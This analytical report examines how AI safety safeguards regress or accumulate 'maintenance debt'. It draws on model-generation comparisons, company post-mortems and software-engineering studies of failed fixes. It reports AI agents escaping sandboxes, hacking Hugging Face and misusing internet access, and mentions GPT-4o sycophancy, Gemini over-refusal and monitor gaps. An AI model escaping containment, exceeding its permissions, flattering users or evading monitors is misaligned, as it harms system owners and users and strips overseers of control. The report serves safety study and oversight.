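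None of these measurements can show why a protection weakened. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, attack success rose by 14.7 percentage points. Gemma 3 was the first in the family to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign this required disrupted the safety training. But Google may also have used different training data or safety training methods, and a more capable model may have given the search more to exploit. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four models, so accepting images does not necessarily make a model less safe.

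The same difficulty affects the commercial models even more. Ford and colleagues accessed them through the developers' online interfaces and could not see the training or any filters around the models, so a rise in harmful answers could have come from a changed filter rather than a worse model. Some of the successors are also different kinds of product. Pixtral Large, for example, is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, not simply a later version of it.

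What happened to the old protection matters for assessing maintenance debt, because the same rise in attack success could have at least four causes, and they would need different repairs.

| What happened | Is it maintenance debt? | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer left an old fix out of the new model | Only if earlier patches had made it hard to carry over | A list of fixes kept, repeated and dropped |
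| A later fix weakened the old one | Yes | Tests of the old jailbreak before and after each round of training |
| The fix survived, but the model gained an ability that attackers can use | No; exposure has grown | Tests of a version trained without that ability |
| The developer decided to permit some answers it used to block | No | Dated versions of the policy |

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, fixes made to the old model's weights do not carry over. The developer has to repeat them using whatever data and notes it kept. A jailbreak that returns in the new model may therefore result from lost records rather than from interactions between patches.

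In de Moura and colleagues' study, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all wrote less safe code than older models for one task, searching a text for something the user specifies. Older models wrote a plain search. The newest ones treated the user's input as a regular expression, a more flexible search pattern that a malicious user can exploit to exhaust the computer's resources. The researchers could identify the unsafe change by reading the code, but not what in the training had encouraged it. The newer models seem to have chosen a more powerful technique, which is different from one patch undoing another.

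### What a developer would have to publish

Mitra asks developers to publish analyses of safety across model generations alongside their capability results, and de Moura and colleagues want each new model compared with its predecessor on every type of weakness. Both practices would make regressions easier to find. To explain a regression, a developer would also have to disclose what it changed and test the changes separately. Companies sometimes explain a failed release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, but systematic evidence would also have to cover successful releases.

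The basic record would be a debt register for each release, showing whether the developer kept, repeated, replaced or dropped each patch. Each entry would also include the results of retesting the original jailbreak on the old and new models. A developer that maintains a regression suite, a set of past failures to rerun after each change, already has most of this information.

Controlled comparisons could then separate the causes. In an invented example, an old model with its old safety training has an attack success rate of 20%. Changing only the architecture raises the rate to 26%, and changing only the safety training lowers it to 18%. If the two changes acted independently, together they would give 20 + 6 − 2 = 24%. If the released model, with both changes, scores 33%, the other nine points come from the combination. The new safety training lowers the rate by two points on the old architecture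 but raises it by seven on the new one, so testing each change alone would not show the whole rise.

This design needs four trained models for two changes and 32 for five, which no developer would train at full size. Leaving out one of the five changes at a time needs six models, including the complete one. This shows how much each change contributes when all the others are present, but not how the changes interact. Smaller models would cost less, but Meng and colleagues found that the same defence can have opposite side effects on different models, so the results might not apply to the large one. The least expensive option is to test the versions that a developer saves before image training, after it, and after each round of safety training. These tests can identify the stage at which a protection disappeared, but they can't fully separate the effects of changes made within that stage.

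The results would have to count refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers separately, and report a rate for each type of harm. The developer would also need to publish results with and without the surrounding filters, and have the same judge or raters score every model generation. Unless the developer also published dated versions of its policy, outsiders could still mistake a deliberate decision to answer more questions for a failed safeguard.

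These measurements could trace a regression to a patch, but showing that maintenance debt is growing would also require a record of engineering time. Outside tests would show a stable model if the attack success rate stayed at 5% for five releases, even if the work needed to keep it there doubled each time.

Publishing a full list of old jailbreaks could help attackers, especially against older models still in use. A developer could instead publish the outcome for each patch without the prompt and let independent evaluators check the prompts in confidence.

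## Company post-mortems of safeguard failures

Developers don't publish most of the records that would explain a regression. After a conspicuous failure, though, a company sometimes publishes a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong, why nobody caught it and what will change. Post-mortems contain details that no outside test could recover, such as which change went live on which day. They are less useful for measuring maintenance debt, because each one covers a single failure and doesn't compare how difficult successive changes were.

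### GPT-4o: improvements that outweighed a safeguard

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considers this a possible safety problem because some users rely on ChatGPT emotionally or are in poor mental health.

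An update like this combines many small adjustments. OpenAI tests each one separately, merges them into one model and then tests the result. During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The choice and relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

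OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Small losses can add up even when each change passes its own test. For example, three rounds of training could together break a refusal that any two would leave intact.

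OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Results were generally good on the other automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model trained to earn approval would be likely to get good ratings, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

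Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, the programmer Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over these testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, and outsiders can't tell how reliable such warnings are because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

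OpenAI responded quickly to the model's sycophancy. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

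This was a safeguard regression, and it resembles the first sign of debt, in which a later fix undoes an earlier one. But the later changes were mostly product improvements, not safety patches, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that earlier patches had made the update harder to test or reverse. OpenAI published its diagnosis a week after the release, called it an early assessment, and said only that each change "may have played a part". Confirming it would have required retraining the model with one change left out at a time, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

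### Grok: instructions that stayed in the code

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update unexpectedly brought back instructions the company had retired, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts.

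xAI removed parts of the instructions experimentally and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread. An instruction to match a user's tone does little harm in a polite conversation, so the failure depended on what people were writing as well as on the old text.

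xAI did not explain why its tests missed the problem. The update left the language model itself unchanged, so no test of the model alone could have caught it.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. More patches followed within days. Willison found a new line telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of earlier Grok versions, xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Another patch, made because Grok was giving its surname as Hitler, told it not to trust outside sources about its identity. This suggests that Grok had been searching the web and finding coverage of its earlier posts. If so, the first failure helped cause the second through the kind of hidden feedback loop that Sculley and colleagues describe.

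In this case, retired instructions turned an ordinary update into an incident, so earlier work did make a later change riskier. But nothing indicates that those instructions were safety patches. The case is better evidence of configuration debt in the software around a model than of debt from accumulated safeguards.

In May 2025, two months before the July update, xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change for Grok's posts on a political topic and promised measures to improve transparency and reliability, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so tighter control over who may edit the prompt would not necessarily have stopped it.

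### Claude: a workaround that hid another fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The faults affected quality, not safety, but the post-mortem documents a mechanism that could also occur in a safety system.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one of the likelier ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. Its engineers added a workaround.

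Anthropic later traced the fault to numerical precision. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025 the company released a rewrite that removed both the mismatch and the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault in a routine that uses approximation to find the most probable tokens quickly. The routine returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and these errors reached users once the workaround was removed.

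Anthropic had followed the usual engineering advice by fixing what it believed was the root cause and then deleting the temporary patch. A debt register would probably not have helped, because engineers would have recorded that the workaround could be removed once the precision problem was solved. A record of why a patch exists covers only the effects the engineers knew about. To find the others, someone has to compare the system's behaviour with and without the patch.

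That comparison would have been difficult here. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The other two faults made the cause harder to find. One had been sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, until a routine change to traffic distribution raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

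Anthropic restored the earlier code for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September, about ten days after the faulty release, and for Opus 3 on 12 September, about two and a half weeks after it. It then replaced the approximate routine, which it had chosen for speed, with an exact one, having found during the investigation that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow. It also developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

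This case clearly shows the second sign of debt, because changing one component broke another that had come to depend on it. It also resembles a correction cascade, except that nobody intended the workaround to correct the second fault.

### Gemini: a correction that went too far

Google's problem with Gemini's image generator in February 2024 began as an attempt to avoid known failures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity.

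The second kind of tuning failed to allow for requests that clearly did not call for a range of people, such as those for particular people in a specific historical setting, and the results were sometimes inaccurate or offensive. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

Raghavan doesn't say why testing missed this. Tests that used only open-ended prompts, such as "someone walking a dog", would have made the tuning look successful, because the tuning was designed for such prompts. Within about three weeks of the launch, Google paused all image generation of people, including for requests that had worked properly. It promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on.

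In this case, a correction for bias increased inaccuracy, which is a cross-risk interaction, and over-refusal also rose. Raghavan writes that the excessive caution developed "over time", which could mean that patches had accumulated, but he doesn't say what changed in that period. A dated list of changes, with the refusal rate after each one, would show whether they had. Without that list, the case shows an overcorrection but doesn't establish maintenance debt.

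### ChatGPT: safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A safeguard can also fail when nobody has changed it. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It described the layers that protect vulnerable users. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct people to crisis services. Classifiers blocked responses that went against this training, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions.

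Parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses an intention to die, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI doesn't explain why its tests didn't lead to an earlier fix, but it says that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, which are more common. A test made up of single messages would not detect this decline.

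OpenAI promised to strengthen the safeguards for long conversations and returned to the subject twice within nine months. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a further update for conversations in which risk emerges gradually. These updates could reflect a growing maintenance burden or ordinary progress on a hard problem. Readers can't tell which unless OpenAI reports how much work each update took.

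The fading is exposure, not debt, because no patch caused it. But OpenAI described another repair that could create debt. Its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content, so the company was adjusting the blocking thresholds. If another team later corrected the scores, the lowered thresholds would block harmless conversations, which is the health service's problem in reverse. OpenAI has not reported that this happened.

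### The controls that followed the July 2026 incidents

By 2026 the companies were also reporting failures by agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for a very long time and sometimes acted outside its restrictions in ways that existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

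On the same day, OpenAI discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They had gained internet access they were not supposed to have.

One of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the full extent of the problem. Their staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The repair did not change the agents' tendency to look for another way out, and by 8 July they had internet access again.

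The incident occurred partly because existing safeguards did not cover the tests that led to it. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It later found that the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had made the monitors it used in the investigation better at recognising the behaviour that occurred.

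The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar gap at Anthropic, whose classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap doesn't by itself show that earlier patches had made the safeguard harder to apply.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside contractor's test environment had wrongly connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a few days later that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. These failures called for different repairs, because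 better isolation would have prevented the first three cases, but in the institute's test the model had permission to be online and misused it.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

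| 2026 | Company | Gap | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Tests did not cover long-running work | Tests based on past failures; monitoring of whole sessions |
| August | OpenAI | Monitors did not cover some internal tests | Mandatory monitoring when highly capable models use tools in training or tests |
| August | OpenAI | One weakness could lead to the internet | Stronger isolation, designed to hold if one part fails |
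| August | OpenAI | Staff were slow to escalate early warnings | Automatic alerts; clearer authority to stop a run |
| August | Anthropic | Models took unauthorised actions during outside tests | New containment and monitoring; rules for outside testers |
| September | Anthropic | Checks before release gave no warning | Tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents |

One of Anthropic's new tests gives a model a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether it stops or breaks the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult, and says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. It attributes this growing difficulty to more capable models, not to the safeguards it has already added.

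The new controls also create dependencies. OpenAI's monitors rely on a model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing, so a training change that affects this reasoning could weaken them. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site and a weak source, reports that OpenAI accidentally let several models' reasoning influence their rewards, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look safer than it is.

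### What the September incident exposed

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI first announced its new controls, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe enough to proceed, had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, according to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

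Monitoring worked better than the restrictions. It detected the access after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

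The delay is the most informative part of the case. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. They may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the alert was not serious, whereas reviewers with no automatic system would have had to decide for themselves. If so, people had come to depend on one safeguard when they operated another, which is the second sign of debt. This is an inference, because OpenAI reports the confusion but not what the reviewers were thinking.

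OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services by a similar route. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system had underrated the severity of some of these. Staff had also misread some alerts, sometimes taking an agent's failure to get the information it requested as evidence that it had not reached the internet, even though its requests had gone out. Training had not prevented the behaviour either, although the reward signal correctly penalised it.

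To close the gap, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, each designed to be sufficient alone, and tightened its restrictions on network traffic. It paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. The second layer will add little protection if both have the same gap, such as a route their designers overlooked.

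Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August measures were insufficient. They failed to prevent unauthorised access but may have limited the harm. In July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about eight days before an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation. In September the monitor reacted within minutes, and the agent only sent questions to a chatbot. The comparison is weak because the July agents had been told to practise hacking, while the September agent had been told to search for information.

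An insufficient control is not necessarily debt. OpenAI says that its response to the July incident required substantial engineering work and delayed its research, but this describes the response as a whole and doesn't show whether the network restrictions it added in September were harder to build than those it added in August.

### What post-mortems leave out

Companies can't report failures until they notice them, which can take months. Anthropic's earliest incident with agents occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In a separate case, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and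 told the Australian government after another 30 days, on 10 September.

Companies decide how much to disclose about their failures. Willison criticised OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy as thin, and the company later published a longer one. Outsiders sometimes find signs of further failures. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI's account of that weekend was complete.

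Companies rarely write post-mortems about changes that cause no problems, so published post-mortems can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Six reported failures in a year would be a rate of 10% if the company had made 60 changes, but 1% if it had made 600. A rise from three reported failures to six could mean that changes had become riskier, that the company had made twice as many, or that it had become more open about failures. The published cases therefore show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they happen or whether the rate is rising.

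Companies' explanations of their own failures can conflict. xAI said that the cause of Grok's posts was independent of the underlying language model. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, Maginative reports, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model on which Grok is built. Both explanations could be partly right, since old instructions might bring out a tendency that the model already had. Running the same instructions on a different model would help separate the two causes, but xAI did not report this test among its experiments on the instructions.

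A company may also prefer to name a cause it has already fixed, even when it reports honestly. Outside investigators can reduce this problem. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own report on the July incident at OpenAI. It examined why the models misbehaved, but it was OpenAI that explained why existing safeguards did not cover the tests. Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR.

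## Studies of patches and debt in ordinary software and machine-learning code

For ordinary software, open-source projects provide better records of failed fixes than company post-mortems do. These projects publish every change to their code, so researchers can take a set of fixes and count how many went wrong.

### How often a fix needs fixing

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied bug fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. They sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and affected users.

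Concurrency bugs were the hardest to repair, and 39% of the fixes for them were incorrect. These bugs arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another, so a programmer can't find the fault by checking each part alone. Faults caused by interactions between safety layers can't be found that way either. Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. That figure alone doesn't prove that inexperience caused the errors, since these developers may have made 27% of the correct fixes too.

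Security patches are a closer match to safety patches because people try to get around both. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They reasoned that a faulty fix would usually need a second one, so they searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the vulnerability or the original fix.

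1. They found more than one change for 22% of the vulnerabilities.
2. They set aside the cases in which all the changes came within 24 hours, because developers often deliver one repair in pieces. This left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total.
3. They read 50 of the 440 by hand. In 26 cases the first fix was incomplete, meaning that it left part of the hole open. In 17 it was regressive, meaning that it introduced a new error. Four cases were both.
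4. They applied these shares to the 14.2%, which gives about 7% incomplete fixes (0.52 × 14.2%) and 5% regressive ones (0.34 × 14.2%).

In all, 39 of the 50 cases involved a faulty fix, which comes to about 11% of all the vulnerabilities. The sample is small, so chance alone could put the true figures between about 5% and 9% for incomplete fixes and between 3% and 7% for regressive ones. The estimates are also more likely too low than too high, because the search missed any second fix that didn't mention the first. For that reason, Li and Paxson don't conclude that security fixes are more reliable than the operating-system fixes in the earlier study.

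The follow-up to a regressive fix typically came after 33 days, but the follow-up to an incomplete one took about half a year. A likely reason is that a regressive fix breaks something people use, and they complain, whereas an incomplete fix leaves the software running normally. A safety team could expect the same imbalance, because customers report over-refusals, but a person who finds that a patched jailbreak still works with different wording has little reason to report it.

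### Flaws that come back as variants

Attackers look for what a patch has missed. In 2019, Google's Project Zero security team began tracking zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) checked how many of the 2020 zero-days closely resembled flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) did the same for the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) covered the full year.

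| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

One attacker exploited four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer between December 2018 and January 2020, using the same method each time. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw didn't stop the attack that had prompted it, so the company had to issue another patch two months later. Apple's developers fixed a different flaw by checking that a number wasn't too large, but they didn't check whether it was too small.

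Stone calls a patch correct if it fully closes the flaw, and comprehensive if it closes the flaw everywhere it occurs. Vendors often block only the route the reported attack used, as the cleaning shop did with "food flavouring".

Most of these variants resulted from narrow repairs rather than from later changes that undid a repair. Google lists only two of the 17 variants from 2022 as regressions of an earlier patch. In one, developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed a bug in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. Regression suites are designed to catch such cases. The other 15 are mainly evidence of exposure to attack, because there is no evidence that the narrow patches made the proper repairs harder.

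The percentages also describe exploited flaws, not patches, so like the companies' post-mortems, they don't measure how often patches fail. Google suggests that the share of variants may have risen because defenders have become better at spotting them, attackers use them more, or vendors fix flaws less thoroughly, and it suspects a mixture of these.

The total number of zero-days is also a poor measure of whether patching is keeping up. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and gives a range of 60 to 100 for the four years before 2025. That range doesn't fit the 41 that Google originally reported for 2022, so the company has presumably revised that figure or changed how it counts. The total can also rise for good reasons, such as faster detection.

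### Whether complexity breeds error

The computer scientist Meir Lehman began formulating his laws of software evolution in the 1970s. One holds that a program in real use has to keep changing or it becomes less useful. Another holds that a program's complexity increases as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce it. The second law is close to the idea of maintenance debt, but it is hard to test, because if a program stays simple, a defender of the law can always say that somebody must have done the work. The law also doesn't imply any particular number of errors.

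Firewalls offer a more direct test. A firewall blocks or passes network traffic according to a list of rules, and administrators add rules as needs arise, much as a safety team adds to a blocklist. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, scored corporate rule sets for complexity and counted their configuration errors. More complex rule sets had more errors, as in a smaller 2004 survey. The 2004 survey had also suggested that rule sets on newer versions of the firewall software had fewer errors, but the 2010 survey did not, so better tools had apparently not solved the problem.

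This is the best evidence here that accumulated rules and errors are correlated, but it has weaknesses. The rule sets in the 2004 survey came from companies that had paid for an audit, and Wool warned that this could have biased the sample towards badly configured firewalls. Wool also had a commercial interest in the conclusion as a co-founder of AlgoSec, which sells software for managing firewall rules. This interest makes an independent replication more desirable.

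A longer list of rules also allows more mistakes. If one rule in a hundred is wrong, a firewall with 100 rules will have one error on average and a firewall with 1,000 will have ten, even though the last rule was no riskier to add than the first. There is maintenance debt only if each new rule is more likely to go wrong as the list grows. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same firewalls over time and record the errors that each change introduced. Comparing different companies' firewalls isn't enough, because a company with a complicated network may have both more rules and rules that are harder to get right.

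Wool went further in the trade magazine *eWeek*, saying that very few highly complex firewalls are well configured. Whatever the cause of the correlation, a safety team could reasonably treat a long rule list as a warning sign, and an auditor who wants to find errors quickly should start with the longest lists.

### Shortcuts that programmers admit to

Programmers often label their own shortcuts with a code comment, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and count the comments automatically. Bhatia and colleagues did this in 2023 for 318 machine-learning projects and 318 other projects. According to *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026), the machine-learning projects had twice the density of admitted debt, and their developers introduced it 140 times faster and removed it 3.7 times faster.

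Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the study on a smaller scale and added projects built on language models since November 2022. They used 159 projects of each kind.

| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Ordinary projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time to a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
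| Median time an admission stays in the code | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admissions later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First admission in a file later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The difference between machine-learning and ordinary projects shrank from a factor of two to 1.27. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this reflects better tools and more mature practice. It could also reflect differences in the samples, because they drew half as many machine-learning projects from the original study and collected a new set of ordinary ones.

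Even the factor of 1.27 is uncertain. Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the comments that their software had flagged in language-model projects and found that 166 (44%) didn't admit any debt. They report no such check for the machine-learning or ordinary projects. If 44% of the comments flagged in machine-learning projects were also flagged wrongly, but only 30% of those in ordinary projects, the corrected rates would both be about 2.3%.

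The published figures for how often developers remove shortcuts in ordinary projects are hard to reconcile. Developers admitted debt in 10,359 files and removed the first admission in 432 of them, which leaves 9,927 in place. The paper gives 14,805 as the total number of admissions, so developers can have removed at most a third of them, yet it reports a removal rate of 55.8%. The figures may measure different things. If developers do almost never remove the first shortcut in a file, that would support the idea that early patches become permanent because everything later builds on them.

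The reported time before the first admission appears in a file has a similar problem. The median for language-model projects is 1,144 days, but the data were collected fewer than 1,100 days after November 2022. Until someone explains these figures, it is better to treat the permanence of early debt as a hypothesis.

The comments are more informative about safety stacks than the rates are. Selvanayagam and colleagues describe three kinds of debt that they consider specific to language-model software: workarounds for faults in other people's model software, code that must wait for an outside update, and postponed work on hardware performance. Together these made up 22.4% of the 143 comments clear enough to classify. One reads "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", referring to a software library. This comment gives a condition for removing a temporary patch, but Anthropic's workaround showed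 that such a note covers only the effects its author knows about.

Alignment, the stage at which developers train a model to behave as intended, accounted for 4% of the admitted debt, compared with 30% for deployment and monitoring. The alignment share may be low because most of the projects were tools and infrastructure, and many of them probably contained little alignment code to comment on. Dividing the number of admissions by the amount of code at each stage would give a more useful comparison.

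*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) examined comments in Python files that use commercial language models, collected in January 2024. Developers admitted debt in 1.77% of the 340,840 comments. Aljohani and Do classified 998 of these admissions by hand. Prompts were the largest source specific to language models, with 66 comments (6.6%), followed by settings such as temperature (4.5%) and the software frameworks that connect models to applications (4.3%). One programmer had left a reminder to fix cases where an addition made the prompt too long.

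Prompt debt is the closest of these categories to a system prompt full of safety rules. Aljohani and Do note that developers keep adjusting prompts as models change and requirements grow, and often choose a quick fix over a lasting one. Their count shows that programmers recognise the problem, but it doesn't measure how much work the debt causes. The 1.77% figure can't be compared directly with the 3.95% in the later study, because the two teams used different detection software and cleaned the comments differently.

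All these studies count shortcuts that developers have labelled, so the results depend on developers' candour as well as on the amount of debt. A careful team that labels every shortcut will appear to have more debt than a careless team that labels none. The counts would also omit an unexplained blocklist term or a behaviour trained into a model's weights.

### Surveys and reviews

A 2024 survey of practitioners by Recupito and colleagues covered nine types of debt in the code and design of AI systems and received 53 responses, according to Tukur and colleagues' overview of earlier research. Respondents mostly described improvised, manual ways of dealing with the debt. With so few responses, chance alone can move a percentage near 50 by about 13 points in either direction. The survey recorded how serious practitioners thought the debt was, not how many hours they spent on it.

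In their review, Tukur and colleagues link 31 types of debt to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. They also collect 34 guidelines, 26 of them about security. The links don't show how often a type of debt leads to harm, because the review can include a type that only one study describes.

The overview suggests that little of the field rests on measurement. Of the seven earlier works it compares, three review other literature, two draw on experience (including the Google paper by Sculley and colleagues), one is the practitioner survey, and only Bhatia and colleagues' study measures debt in code. Tukur and colleagues treat these seven as the closest predecessors of their review, but the seven may not be typical of the 60 studies it covers.

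None of the review's three research questions concerns what happens when safeguards accumulate, though Tukur and colleagues acknowledge that research rarely examines how accumulated debt weakens safety and security over time. Some of their guidelines would add safeguards, such as adversarial training, which Duddu and colleagues explain can weaken privacy. A team that followed all 34 guidelines without testing for such side effects could worsen the problem it was trying to solve.

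### What carries over to safety stacks

How well these findings apply depends on the layer. Much of a safety stack is ordinary software, including blocklists, permissions, thresholds and network restrictions. Engineers can read, test and delete the rules in these layers, so the studies of bug fixes and firewalls apply almost directly. The pattern Stone describes has already occurred with a model as the attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff closed a known weakness after a security incident, and within days the company's agents had found another way onto the internet.

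A line in a system prompt is an intermediate case. Anyone with access can read and delete it, but they can't tell from reading it how the model will apply it. For example, the three lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 looked like instructions about tone.

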